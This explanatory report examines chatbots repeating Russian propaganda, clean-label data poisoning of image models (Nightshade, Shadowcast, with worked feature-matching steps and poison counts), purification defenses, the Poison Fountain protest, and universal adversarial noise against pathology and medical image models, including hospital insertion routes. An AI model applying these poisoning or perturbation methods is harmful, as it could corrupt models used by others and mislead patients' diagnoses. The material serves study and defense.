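The wording of the questions also matters. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a "malign actor" who wanted the chatbot to produce misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around its safeguards. The later test with NPR used only neutral questions and questions that assumed the claim was true. The fall in how often chatbots repeated the claims, from a third to about a quarter, therefore does not show that they improved. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study of four chatbots, found that almost a fifth of answers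 about the war in Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The share was just over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for manipulative ones, according to the Odessa Journal.

The subject of a question had an even clearer effect in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. Three of their questions concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to these questions cited Pravda. All 34 citations of Pravda came from the 320 answers about narrower claims. GDI chose only narrower topics, and Demos chose claims so lurid that mainstream media would seldom discuss them.

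In the Alyukov study, Copilot cited Pravda in 28 of 104 answers and Grok in 6, while ChatGPT and Gemini never did. Yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and counting links to Pravda would have missed all 14.

Search settings also make the findings harder to interpret. Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary web versions and left it to each chatbot whether to search (*Additional methodological details appendix*, 2025). Demos tested models that developers use directly, including the small GPT-4.1 Mini, and such models can behave differently from the finished apps. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to identify the sources.

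The same model may answer a question differently each time. GDI asked Mistral about the Ukrainian village eight times, and its answers ranged from reporting no evidence of a Russian takeover to stating the takeover as fact. In the Alyukov study, Gemini's answers to the same question disagreed about whether a claim was true 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots.

None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users see propaganda. The American Sunlight Project estimated that chatbots give about 504,000 "Russian-influenced" answers a month in the EU, by multiplying the likely number of answers about Ukraine by the 18% that Maristany de las Casas had found. But the 18% includes answers to manipulative questions, and an answer that cites a Russian source may also contradict it. At the 10% rate for neutral questions, the estimate would be about 280,000. Other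 parts of the calculation probably lower the total, such as the assumption that each person who uses chatbots for news does so only once a month.

NPR compared chatbots with traditional search engines, which people may use instead. It counted a search as a failure if all the relevant results on the first page repeated the false claim. By that measure, chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time.

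### Deliberate seeding or a lack of better sources

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat these claims. One explanation is that Russian operations publish them online to influence AI answers. Alyukov and colleagues favour another explanation, data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Bixonimania was an extreme example because the disease was invented. A search on such a topic returns whatever exists, and the chatbot builds its answer from that.

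There is good evidence that someone wants to influence chatbots. Viginum found that the Pravda network uses search engine optimisation to make its pages rank higher in search results. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, said at a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard connects Dougan with other fake news sites but does not show that he runs Pravda.

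Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) reports on internal documents, leaked in May 2026, from an organisation working for the Kremlin. They describe a fake German-language Wikipedia meant to supply ChatGPT and similar systems with false information. The site already had more than 200,000 pages. This operation was separate from Pravda, and the documents show what its operators intended but not whether chatbots used the pages.

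Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming should produce Pravda citations on all kinds of questions, but they found them only on narrow ones, which is evidence for data voids. The network also copies pro-Kremlin material wholesale and does not seem to pick out neglected topics. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has likewise found that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

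This pattern does not rule out deliberate seeding, because an operation that flooded the web to reach chatbots would also succeed mainly where few better pages compete with its own. Seeding would put the Pravda pages online, and a shortage of reliable coverage would make searches more likely to return them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target gaps in coverage, although they doubt that this one does. They describe their study as preliminary. It used 13 questions on a single day, and they could not fully rule out that models had invented some of the false answers.

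GDI ran a more direct test by removing 191 suspect sites from Claude's search. Before the removal, these sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and afterwards for only one. Agreement with the false claims did not fall noticeably. Ten answers agreed in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to detect a modest effect. If larger tests confirm this, blocking known propaganda sites will not be enough, probably because other sites carry the same claims. NewsGuard similarly notes that if Pravda were blocked, its stories would still be available from the original sources.

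None of these tests shows whether the network has also affected what models learn in training. A link in a chatbot's answer is evidence that it looked the page up. NewsGuard describes how propaganda could saturate training data, but the chatbots it tested answered with their usual combination of training and search. A proper test would look for Pravda articles in a training corpus, then question the resulting model with search turned off. It would also need a comparison model trained without those articles, because the same claims appear elsewhere on the web.

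### The developers' replies

Google told NPR that it disagreed with the method because many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context and links. It also called the questions rare and unrepresentative of normal use. Alyukov and colleagues agree that users are unlikely to encounter such claims normally. Google's objection about context is weaker for answers like one from Meta AI, which presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and expressed no doubt until the sixth paragraph.

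Nilsson-Julien reports that OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model the company has since retired and had never offered in the public version of ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant, Vibe Work, which has additional checks. These are fair objections to applying the Demos figure to current apps, but many companies build their own products on the raw models. xAI and Google had not replied to Nilsson-Julien by publication.

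Anthropic said it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or when a source has a particular viewpoint. This fits GDI's finding that Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated, compared with 20% for Mistral. But NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. Meta said it has safeguards at every stage, from filtering the training data to safety training.

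Microsoft said that its answers were based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary, and Google said it had also updated some of its answers. These corrections fix claims that journalists have already found, but the next false story will again start out with little reliable coverage. Only the companies can measure how often people ask about such stories, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregate figures on how people use their chatbots.

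## Altered images that teach a model the wrong concept

Poisoned images can be much harder to spot than the bixonimania papers, which were obviously fake to anyone who opened them. In clean-label poisoning, an attacker adds a small perturbation to a photograph of a dog before a model trains on it. The photograph still looks like a dog and has a truthful caption, but the model learns something false about dogs. Other attacks use small perturbations to fool a model that has already been trained.

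### Feature matching

Before a text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns from a training picture, a feature extractor converts the picture into an embedding. The generator then learns which embeddings go with which captions. When a user asks for a dog, the generator produces an embedding and converts it into a picture. An attacker who alters dog photos so that their embeddings resemble those of cats can therefore teach the generator to draw cats when a user asks for a dog.

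The method for doing this, feature matching, is an optimisation problem:

minimise the distance between F(x + δ) and F(a), with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction

Here x is the photo, δ is the perturbation, F is the feature extractor and a is a picture of the other concept. Real embeddings are much longer, but an invented example with two numbers is enough to show the steps:

1. The attacker chooses a photo of a dog with the caption "a dog on a beach". Its embedding is (0.9, 0.1).
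2. The attacker chooses a typical picture of a cat, with the embedding (0.1, 0.9). The distance between the two is √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13.
3. The attacker changes the dog photo's pixels in small steps that bring its embedding closer to the cat's. It ends at (0.2, 0.8), a distance of 0.14. The photo still shows a dog.
4. The attacker posts the photo with its original caption, and a developer collects both.
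5. In training, the generator receives "a dog on a beach" together with the embedding (0.2, 0.8). Training adjusts the parameters so that "dog" leads slightly more towards cats.

### Nightshade's attack on image generators

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, used feature matching against four text-to-image generators. Instead of limiting the change to each pixel, they limited how different the picture looks, as estimated by a measure called LPIPS:

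minimise |F(x + δ) − F(a)|² + α × max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

The second term is a penalty with weight α. It is zero while the visible change stays within the budget p, here 0.07, and grows once the change exceeds p.

The researchers trained one generator from scratch on a million captioned images. They also updated three existing ones, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new images each. They attacked 121 concepts, 91 of them objects and 30 art styles. An attack counted as successful when CLIP classified the generated picture as something other than the requested concept. By this measure, unpoisoned generators went wrong less than 8% of the time.

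For comparison, the team first tried plain mislabeling, such as cat pictures with dog captions. In the generator trained from scratch, 500 mislabeled images gave a success rate of 77%, and 1,000 gave 92%. Nightshade reached 70–80% with 50 images per concept and more than 84% with 200. Generated pictures that still counted as correct were often deformed, such as a dog with six legs. After 50 poisoned images, people considered only 20% of these pictures usable.

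Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to consistency. Ordinary dog photos vary in pose, background and caption, so their effects on a model partly cancel out. Nightshade uses captions that focus on the attacked word, and its cat pictures come from a generator prompted for a plain photo of a cat. The poisoned samples therefore all push the model in nearly the same direction.

### Rare concepts in large datasets

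The researchers also examined LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images. More than 92% of the nouns in its captions each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the total. To corrupt one concept, an attacker has to outweigh only the images related to it, so the rest of the dataset offers little protection.

In the generator trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed for a 90% success rate grew in proportion to the number of related clean images. On average it was about 2% of them. Each concept had about 2,260 related images in the million-image dataset, which gives:

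2% × 2,260 = about 45 poisoned images, or 0.0045% of the dataset

Unlike the trigger of the gibberish backdoor, a word like "dog" appears in many clean captions, and each of them weakens the attack. About 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic's images, or 600,000, have captions that mention dogs. If the 2% ratio held at that scale, an attacker would need at least 12,000 poisoned images to corrupt "dog" in a generator trained from scratch on the whole dataset.

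The widely quoted figure of 100 images for Stable Diffusion XL comes from a situation that was easier for the attacker. The model had already learned from hundreds of millions of images, but the poisoned images were added in a later update with only 100,000 clean ones. If dogs appeared in the same 0.1% of images, such an update would contain about 100 clean dog pictures, about as many as the poisoned ones. Developers commonly update existing models in this way. The damage can also last. A copy of Stable Diffusion 2 poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

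### Spread to related concepts

A developer might hope to avoid a poisoned word by replacing "dog" with "puppy" in users' prompts. Shan and colleagues found that this would not help, because related words have similar embeddings. They measured the distance between each word and the poisoned concept in Stable Diffusion XL. In their dataset analysis, they treated words less than 4.8 apart as related. The table shows how often the generator then drew the wrong thing:

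| Distance from poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poisoned images | 200 poisoned images | 300 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

For the most distant concepts, the poisoned generator fails no more often than an unpoisoned one. But distance does not capture every connection between concepts. Poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter whose name is not close to that phrase.

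When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts at once, the generator did badly on all prompts, including those that nobody had attacked. The score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, where random noise scores 0.20. The attack used 100 poisoned images per concept, or 25,000 in all. Added to the usual 100,000 clean images, these would make up a fifth of the update, so damaging the whole model takes far more poisoned images than corrupting one concept.

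### Shadowcast's attack on models that describe images

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied feature matching to models that answer questions about pictures. These models turn images into text, so the attacker reverses the roles of the two concepts. To make a model call junk food healthy, the attacker takes a photo of healthy food with a caption praising its nutrients, and alters the photo until its embedding resembles that of a hamburger and fries. The model learns to respond to junk-food embeddings with praise for healthy food, and later gives the same praise when shown unaltered photos of hamburgers.

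Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 3,500 clean image descriptions and between 5 and 200 poisoned ones. The perturbation budget ε was 8/255. They then tested the model on 200 new photos for each attacked concept.

The label attack was designed to make the model misidentify what an image shows. One version made it identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden, and another made it mistake a car's engine warning light for the low-fuel light. The success rate passed 60% with 30 poisoned samples. With 50, it was above 95% for the politicians and above 80% for the warning lights.

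The persuasion attack was meant to produce misleading explanations. Asked whether a hamburger and fries were healthy, a model poisoned with 100 samples said yes and praised the vitamins in the tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. A user looking at the photo might notice that most of these vegetables were missing, and human raters found the junk-food answers slightly less relevant to the pictures. The other persuasion test made the model present video games as good for physical health, but the clean model already did this for roughly half the photos.

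Scores on two standard benchmarks hardly changed, so neither would have revealed the poisoning. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The dataset was small, so fifty poisoned samples made up about 1.4% of it. The part of the model that produces image embeddings also stayed fixed during fine-tuning. In the main experiments, the attacker had used that same part to design the poison, so every altered photo kept its false embedding throughout training.

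Both teams also tested whether the poison transfers to other models. With 200 poisoned images, Nightshade's success rate was 72–90% when the poison was made with one generator and used against another, compared with 87–96% when the generators matched. Shadowcast lost more of its effect but usually still worked. The exception was junk-food poison made with the model MiniGPT-v2, where adding more samples did not reliably strengthen the attack on LLaVA. *CBV* (2026) used clean-label samples to plant backdoors in four image-describing models, including Qwen-2.5-VL, and outperformed an earlier clean-label method.

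### Compression, filters and new captions

Xu and colleagues found that three of their four attacks still worked after they applied JPEG compression to every training image. This compression discards fine detail, so it might have removed the faint perturbations. Simulating the compression while designing the poison made most of the attacks stronger. Randomly cropping and resizing the images during training did not stop the attacks. The team did not test filters or purification methods.

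Shan and colleagues tested several filters against Nightshade, including one that removes images that do not seem to match their captions. It caught 89% of the crudely mislabeled images but only 47% of Nightshade's, and discarded 10% of the clean data in both cases. Filtering lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 4%. However, the researchers had started with 300 poisoned images per concept, so about 159 remained, which was still more than enough. If they had started with only 100, the filter would have left about 53, close to the number that gave a 70–80% success rate.

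Replacing all the captions with machine-written ones helped just as little, lowering the success rate by less than 6%. The captioning model described the poisoned photo as a dog, as the attacker wanted. An attacker can also poison the captioning model itself. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes earlier research that did this so that the model's errors would pass into the training data of image generators. Shadowcast shows that a small amount of poisoned data can make a model misdescribe pictures.

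### Removing the perturbation

Purification tries to restore the image instead of discarding it. The most direct test on Nightshade is *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can download Nightshade and produce as many pairs of original and poisoned images as they like, so the team trained a neural network on such examples. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain how it works:

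1. The network estimates the perturbation in an image.
2. A measure of the estimate's complexity, its entropy, determines whether to flag the image as poisoned.
3. If so, the program subtracts the estimate: cleaned image = poisoned image − estimated perturbation.

LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. Martin and colleagues found that Nightshade's perturbations have a regular structure that follows the picture's content, which helps explain why software can recognise them. Combining Nightshade with Glaze, a related tool from the same group, made the images easier to detect.

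Shan and colleagues argued that even a perfect detector would help artists, because developers would leave the flagged images out of training. LightShed undermines this argument by making the images usable again.

Newer image-editing models may make specialised removal software unnecessary. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) defeated six protection schemes by instructing such models to remove noise. The six included Mist, another tool against style copying, but not Nightshade. To test Mist, the researchers trained a generator on 19 protected Van Gogh paintings and checked whether Van Gogh was among CLIP's three best guesses about the style of its pictures. He was for 1.3% of pictures without removing the noise first, and for 74.6% after removing it. The copies were still far from perfect, since Van Gogh was the first guess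 for only 4.1%. LightShed did badly on Mist in the same study, so its results on Nightshade may not apply to every tool.

An artist also has only one chance to protect a published picture. Bimal Viswanath, one of the researchers, said in UT San Antonio's *New study warns that everyday AI tools are defeating state-of-the-art image protections* that an adversary can keep trying after publication. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) found that one successful purification removes most of the protection, after which anyone can edit the image freely. It also found that protective perturbations transfer poorly between different kinds of models.

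Tool developers responded with an updated version of Glaze, but *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found it no better at resisting a method that adds noise and then enlarges the picture. That check used the work of only one cartoonist. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) introduced perturbations that target the purifying model and exploit its weak control over fine detail. Pleimling and colleagues tried to harden one of the six schemes by including their own noise remover in its design, but only about three of 17 images stayed protected.

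Purifying every training image would take a lot of computing time and could make the model less accurate. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested purification on poisoned image databases rather than training data. Purification cut the success of a clean-label attack by about 65 percentage points, but it also lowered the system's accuracy without any attack from 82% to 70%. Cleaning 335,135 images took about 23 hours on four graphics processors. At that speed, LAION-Aesthetic would take about 165,000 processor-hours, more than the 150,000 that Shan and colleagues give for training the first Stable Diffusion. Developers therefore have good reason to run a detector first and purify only the images it flags.

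### Protest or collateral damage

Artists wanted these tools because developers had trained models on their work without asking or paying. The illustrator Paloma McClain turned to Glaze after learning that several models had used her art, according to TRT World's *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats*. Glaze makes it harder to copy one artist's style from a small set of pictures, while Nightshade is meant to damage the model itself. Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a way to make it costly for developers to ignore websites' requests that crawlers stay away, which websites cannot enforce. Artists downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. By June 2025 the two tools together had almost nine million downloads, according to the University of Cambridge, but downloads don't show how many poisoned images ended up in training data.

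The main objection is that a damaged model fails all its users, including those who had no part in collecting the images. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) adds that large AI companies filter their data, while hospitals and banks may use models with narrower datasets and fewer checks. This danger seems limited for Nightshade images, because the captioning model in Shan and colleagues' experiment still recognised what the poisoned photos showed, and a generator that draws cats instead of dogs is unlikely to hurt anyone.

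False text and faulty code could do more harm. In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began encouraging website owners to link to pages of corrupted material for AI crawlers to collect. Red Hot Cyber reports that the pages are likely to contain code with hard-to-detect errors, and that five people run the project. Its members work for major US AI companies, according to the source behind Futurism's account. If a coding assistant learned such errors, they could end up in the software of people outside the dispute.

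Supporters compare poisoning to older forms of sabotage in labour disputes. An essay republished by SoylentNews, *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, mentions hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. It argues that breaking the law can be justified when legal practices cause serious injustice, but acknowledges that people who poison data might be prosecuted under US or British computer misuse laws. *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*, a French article from April 2026, also asks whether the practice is a crime or legitimate resistance.

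The essay also repeats the overstated claim that 250 documents can compromise a model of any size. The research behind that claim inspired Poison Fountain's organisers, but the protesters want to make models worse in general, which takes a larger share of the data than planting a single backdoor. A small group would struggle to supply that much.

These studies and news reports contain no evidence that Nightshade or Poison Fountain has damaged a commercial model. Shan and colleagues tested only open generators, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial ones. A company that noticed damage could return to an earlier version of its model before the public saw anything. The protest would then have cost the company money, as Nightshade's creators intended, but left no evidence that outsiders could check.

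## A fixed noise pattern that misleads cancer-image models

Nightshade and Shadowcast corrupt the images a model trains on. Misleading a model that is already trained usually takes a separate calculation for each image. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead computed one pattern of faint noise that disrupts cancer-image models on almost any tissue sample. They call the pattern universal because it works on new images, and transferable because it works on models they did not use to make it.

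### From tissue slide to embedding

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope, usually after staining them pink and purple to make the cells visible. Scanners turn the glass slides into digital images that often exceed a billion pixels. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, explain that these images are too large for a model to process at once. Most systems therefore cut the image into small patches, analyse each one, and combine the results into a prediction for the whole slide.

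A pathology foundation model does the first part of this work. Its developers pretrain it on as many as millions of slides, and it then converts any patch into an embedding. A hospital or company can add a small classifier for its own purpose. Wang and colleagues used a very simple kind, which gives each tissue type a score and picks the highest:

score for type k = wₖ · f(x) + bₖ

Here f(x) is the embedding of patch x, and the classifier learns only the weights wₖ and the constants bₖ. Training it took less than two seconds because the foundation model stayed fixed and had already computed the embeddings.

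The classifier receives the embedding f(x) rather than the patch itself. If an attacker changes f(x) enough, all the scores become unreliable, and so does any other program that uses the same embedding, such as one that grades tumours or searches for similar cases.

### One pattern for all images

The attack needs no labels and aims at no particular wrong answer. It looks for a single pattern δ that makes the clean and altered versions of each patch as dissimilar as possible to the model:

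minimise the average of cos(f(x), f(x + δ)) over many patches x, with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. This attack only moves an embedding away from its original position, whereas Nightshade's feature matching moves it towards a chosen target.

The search starts with a blank pattern and repeats three steps:

1. The program adds the current pattern to five patches.
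2. The foundation model computes embeddings for the clean and altered versions.
3. The program adjusts the pattern slightly to make the embeddings less similar, and cuts back any value that exceeds ε.

Wang and colleagues went through 900 patches ten times in this way, making 1,800 adjustments in about 13 minutes on one graphics card. Using all 100,000 available patches did not make the pattern significantly more effective.

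The perturbation budget ε was 20 on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, as shown by the formula for the size of each adjustment, which divides ε by 255. A pixel could change by up to 20 levels, or 7.8% of the full range, compared with 8 levels in Shadowcast and 16 in the attack on medical image databases. Such small changes can add up across a whole patch, as they do in a linear model.

Two further techniques helped the pattern work against other models. At each step, the program applied the pattern to only about half of the patch, chosen at random. It also ignored the part of the model that relates different areas of a patch. Without these restrictions, the pattern was more effective against the model used to build it but less effective against others, because it exploited quirks specific to that model.

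The researchers also built more specialised perturbations, for an attacker who knows more about the target. The model they attacked, UNI2-h, classified 97.37% of clean patches correctly. This was its accuracy under attack:

| Perturbation | What the attacker must know | Patches used to build it | New patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different one for each patch | The exact image | 0.00% | 95.00% |
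| One for each tissue type | The tissue type | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| One for everything | Nothing about the image | 14.10% | 12.27% |

A perturbation designed for one patch makes the model fail completely on that patch but has almost no effect on others. The universal pattern works about as well on new images as on those used to build it, so an attacker could prepare it long before seeing a patient's slide.

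### Accuracy under attack

The 100,000 patches came from 86 slides of colorectal cancer and normal tissue, sorted into nine types such as fat, muscle and tumour. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier for each of seven foundation models on clean patches, then tested each one on 7,180 patches from 50 other patients. They built the pattern with UNI2-h alone, without access to the parameters of the other six models, and then tested it on those models too.

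They also tried the pattern on two convolutional networks, KimiaNet and CSCO. Convolutional networks pass small filters over an image, whereas the seven foundation models are vision transformers, which divide it into square tiles and compare the tiles. These are some of the results:

| Model | Test images | Clean accuracy | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Colorectal tissue, nine types | 97.37% | 12.27% |
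| Virchow2 | Colorectal tissue, nine types | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Colorectal tissue, nine types | 96.42% | 48.69% |
| KimiaNet | Lung and colon tissue | 92.75% | 46.89% |
| CSCO | Lung and colon tissue | 83.14% | 20.01% |
| KimiaNet | Six tumour types | 87.21% | 57.51% |
| CSCO | Six tumour types | 51.03% | 11.59% |

Random guessing among nine types would be right about 11% of the time, so UNI2-h did hardly better than chance. The lung and colon dataset has five classes, so CSCO's 20.01% is also at chance level. Random noise under the same perturbation limit had almost no effect on the foundation models. The fast gradient sign method, applied to each image separately, lowered UNI2-h's accuracy only to 67.2%.

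The six tumour types came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which was not used to build the pattern. On these images, the foundation models lost between 16.1 and 51.6 percentage points. A preprint of the study, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), gave a drop of about 20% across all the models, so the size of the effect on unfamiliar data is less certain than the colorectal results.

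Patches of smooth muscle resisted the attack better than patches of other tissue. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the muscle's dense, nearly uniform texture. Models recognise muscle by broad features, which fine-grained noise cannot fully disrupt. Tumours and clusters of immune cells vary much more in texture, and fat consists largely of empty background.

The altered embeddings bunch together, so another possible explanation is that the bunch happens to lie nearest to muscle. The classifier would then label many patches as muscle, including those that really are muscle. The researchers found that no single wrong label dominated for UNI2-h, which counts against this idea, but the distribution of wrong labels differed between models.

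Because patients are diagnosed from whole slides rather than single patches, Wang and colleagues also attacked SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about a slide using the embeddings of its patches. For this test, they built the pattern with the same model that supplies SlideChat's embeddings, which favoured the attacker. SlideChat's accuracy on whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors, which helps doctors decide on hormone treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Its accuracy across all the diagnostic questions fell from 54.2% to 49.1%.

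The researchers write that damage to individual patches accumulates across the slide. But SlideChat lost only 5 percentage points, compared with the 85 that UNI2-h lost on patches. SlideChat also got nearly half the questions wrong without any attack, so it had less accuracy to lose.

### Why the damage spreads to other tasks and models

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, by Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, directly compares attacks on embeddings with attacks on single tasks, using models trained on everyday photographs. With no attack, a classifier using a small version of the model DINOv2 reached 96.3% accuracy. A segmentation program, which marks the outline of each object, scored 81.4% using the same model.

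A perturbation designed to disrupt segmentation cut the segmentation score to 9.2%, but the classifier still got 40.6% of images right. A perturbation aimed only at the embeddings of the image's tiles cut segmentation to 11.6% and classification to 0.1%. Attacks on embeddings also made image search almost useless and badly damaged captions. An attacker can therefore do nearly as much harm without knowing what a hospital uses a foundation model for.

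Pulfer and colleagues found, however, that their perturbations seldom worked on a different model. Their noise was much weaker. They fixed its average strength with a standard measure of image quality, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, at 40 decibels:

40 = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared change)

This gives a mean squared change of 6.5, or a typical change of about 2.5 brightness levels, compared with a limit of 20 in the pathology study. Their models had also learned from photographs by several methods, and each perturbation was made for one image.

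Pathology models may have more in common with one another. The universal pattern contains dark specks that resemble scattered cell nuclei. Pathologists judge tumours partly by the shape and density of nuclei. Wang and colleagues suggest that all pathology models learn to give nuclei a lot of weight, so false nuclei mislead all of them. The pattern also shows a faint grid that matches the tiles of a vision transformer. The false nuclei are a better explanation than the grid, because KimiaNet and CSCO also make errors and do not use tiles. But this explanation rests on the pattern's appearance. An experiment could test it by removing the specks and keeping the rest of the noise.

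The pathology tests also left every foundation model unchanged, which helps an attacker who can download the same model. Pulfer and colleagues used a public model to build attacks, then tried them on versions that had received further training. When they retrained all of DINOv2's parameters, accuracy under attack was 92.4%, compared with 0.2% for the unchanged model. When they trained only a small add-on, which takes less computation, accuracy was 10.4%. A hospital that fully retrains its model may therefore also gain some protection, although nobody has shown this for the universal pathology pattern.

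### Whether the noise is visible

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call the changes visually imperceptible. But they describe the altered colorectal patches as "almost indistinguishable" from the originals, and they report "clear visual perturbations" on the tumour dataset. In their tests, a larger ε made the attack stronger but easier to see. The main text reports no test of whether pathologists could tell altered images from clean ones.

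In an earlier study, *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) did check with one physician, who viewed three patches of kidney tumour, each with 50 strengths of noise. The physician began to notice the noise at an ε of 0.13 when it was computed with a vision transformer, and at 0.19 with a convolutional network. If their scale runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the universal pattern's ε limit of 0.078 is below both thresholds.

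That comparison only weakly supports calling the pattern "imperceptible". One observer is too few, and a pattern with a grid and false nuclei may look different from noise computed for a single image. On a whole slide, the 224-pixel pattern would also repeat thousands of times, so a pathologist who zoomed out might notice the repetition even if no single patch looked odd.

### A plausible wrong diagnosis

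The universal pattern produces scattered errors, and people would soon notice if a system suddenly misread most of its slides. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attack meant to be harder to detect. It targets models that give written answers to questions about medical images, and it aims to produce a wrong diagnosis that a doctor might believe.

For each image, a language model first writes a false but plausible finding. A second program marks the area that matters for the diagnosis, which the attack leaves untouched. The attacker then changes up to ten square areas of the background so that their embeddings resemble those of a target picture carrying the false finding. The optimisation includes a further term, where A is the amount of attention that the model gives to an area:

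log A(diagnostic area) − log A(altered background)

Reducing this term shifts the model's attention from the diseased tissue towards the altered background. In one example, a model reported a possible brain tumour in the original scan but described the altered version as normal.

Ghosh and colleagues computed the perturbations with four versions of CLIP, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels, and tested them on six other models. GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving high marks when the diagnosis had changed but still suited the type of image. On chest X-rays, the attack scored 0.71 to 0.80 against three open models, 0.46 against GPT-5 and 0.43 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are not error rates, because they compare a model's answers before and after the attack, and the first answer may already have been wrong.

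This study also calls its changes imperceptible, but this one had people check. Three medical interns rated the quality of the altered images at an average of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 means the changes are noticeable but the image is still readable, and 5 means there is no visible difference. The interns evidently noticed changes in many of the images.

The universal pattern is prepared in advance, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives. The background attack gives the attacker some control over that answer but needs a new calculation for every image. Ghosh and colleagues expect it to work less well on pathology slides, because tissue fills most of the picture and leaves little background to alter.

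### Access and motive in hospitals

A slide image passes through the scanner, the hospital network, an archive and sometimes a cloud service before it reaches the model. Patients or doctors who want a second opinion may also upload it through a website. Wang and colleagues list all of these as places where an intruder or insider could add the pattern. They also suggest that someone could etch the pattern into glass slides or coverslips during manufacture, so the scanner would record it along with the tissue. They present these as possible routes and describe no case of anyone using one.

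The researchers added the pattern to patches that the software had already cut out, so the pattern always lined up with the patch. Someone altering a whole archived slide would have to know where the software would later cut it and at what magnification, or use a pattern that still works when shifted or resized. The main text reports no test of this. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their own perturbations stop working after resizing or flipping, which limits the danger outside the laboratory.

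In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues argued that people could have a financial motive to alter medical images slightly, even though an intruder with access to the archive could simply delete or swap them. They made the same argument in the journal *Science* in 2019. US insurers often demand a particular test result before they pay for treatment, and some healthcare providers already choose billing codes that bring in more than they should. One estimate put the cost of medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. If insurers began to require confirmation by an algorithm, a provider could alter a scan slightly to get a diagnosis that the insurer would pay for.

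Such a provider would not need to break into any system, because submitting the image is part of the job. Altering the image would also be harder to detect than substituting another patient's scan. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect a swap by comparing the image with earlier ones from the same person. A small perturbation preserves those personal features. In borderline cases, where specialists disagree, even an expert review might not expose the fraud.

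Drug trials provide another motive for attacks. Finlayson and colleagues expected regulators to rely increasingly on algorithms that measure a patient's response from images, and a company with a lot of revenue at stake could skew those measurements. Their test attacks on classifiers for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer all succeeded, including those made without access to the model. But the argument about fraud depended on a prediction that insurers would hand such decisions to algorithms.

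Fraud requires a particular false result, so it needs a perturbation made for one image. The universal pattern would be better suited to sabotage, or to an attack on one patient whose slide the attacker had never seen. Old software could leave hospitals vulnerable to either kind of attack for years. In 2013, for example, most US hospitals still used a 1978 catalogue of diagnostic codes, although its replacement had existed since 1990.

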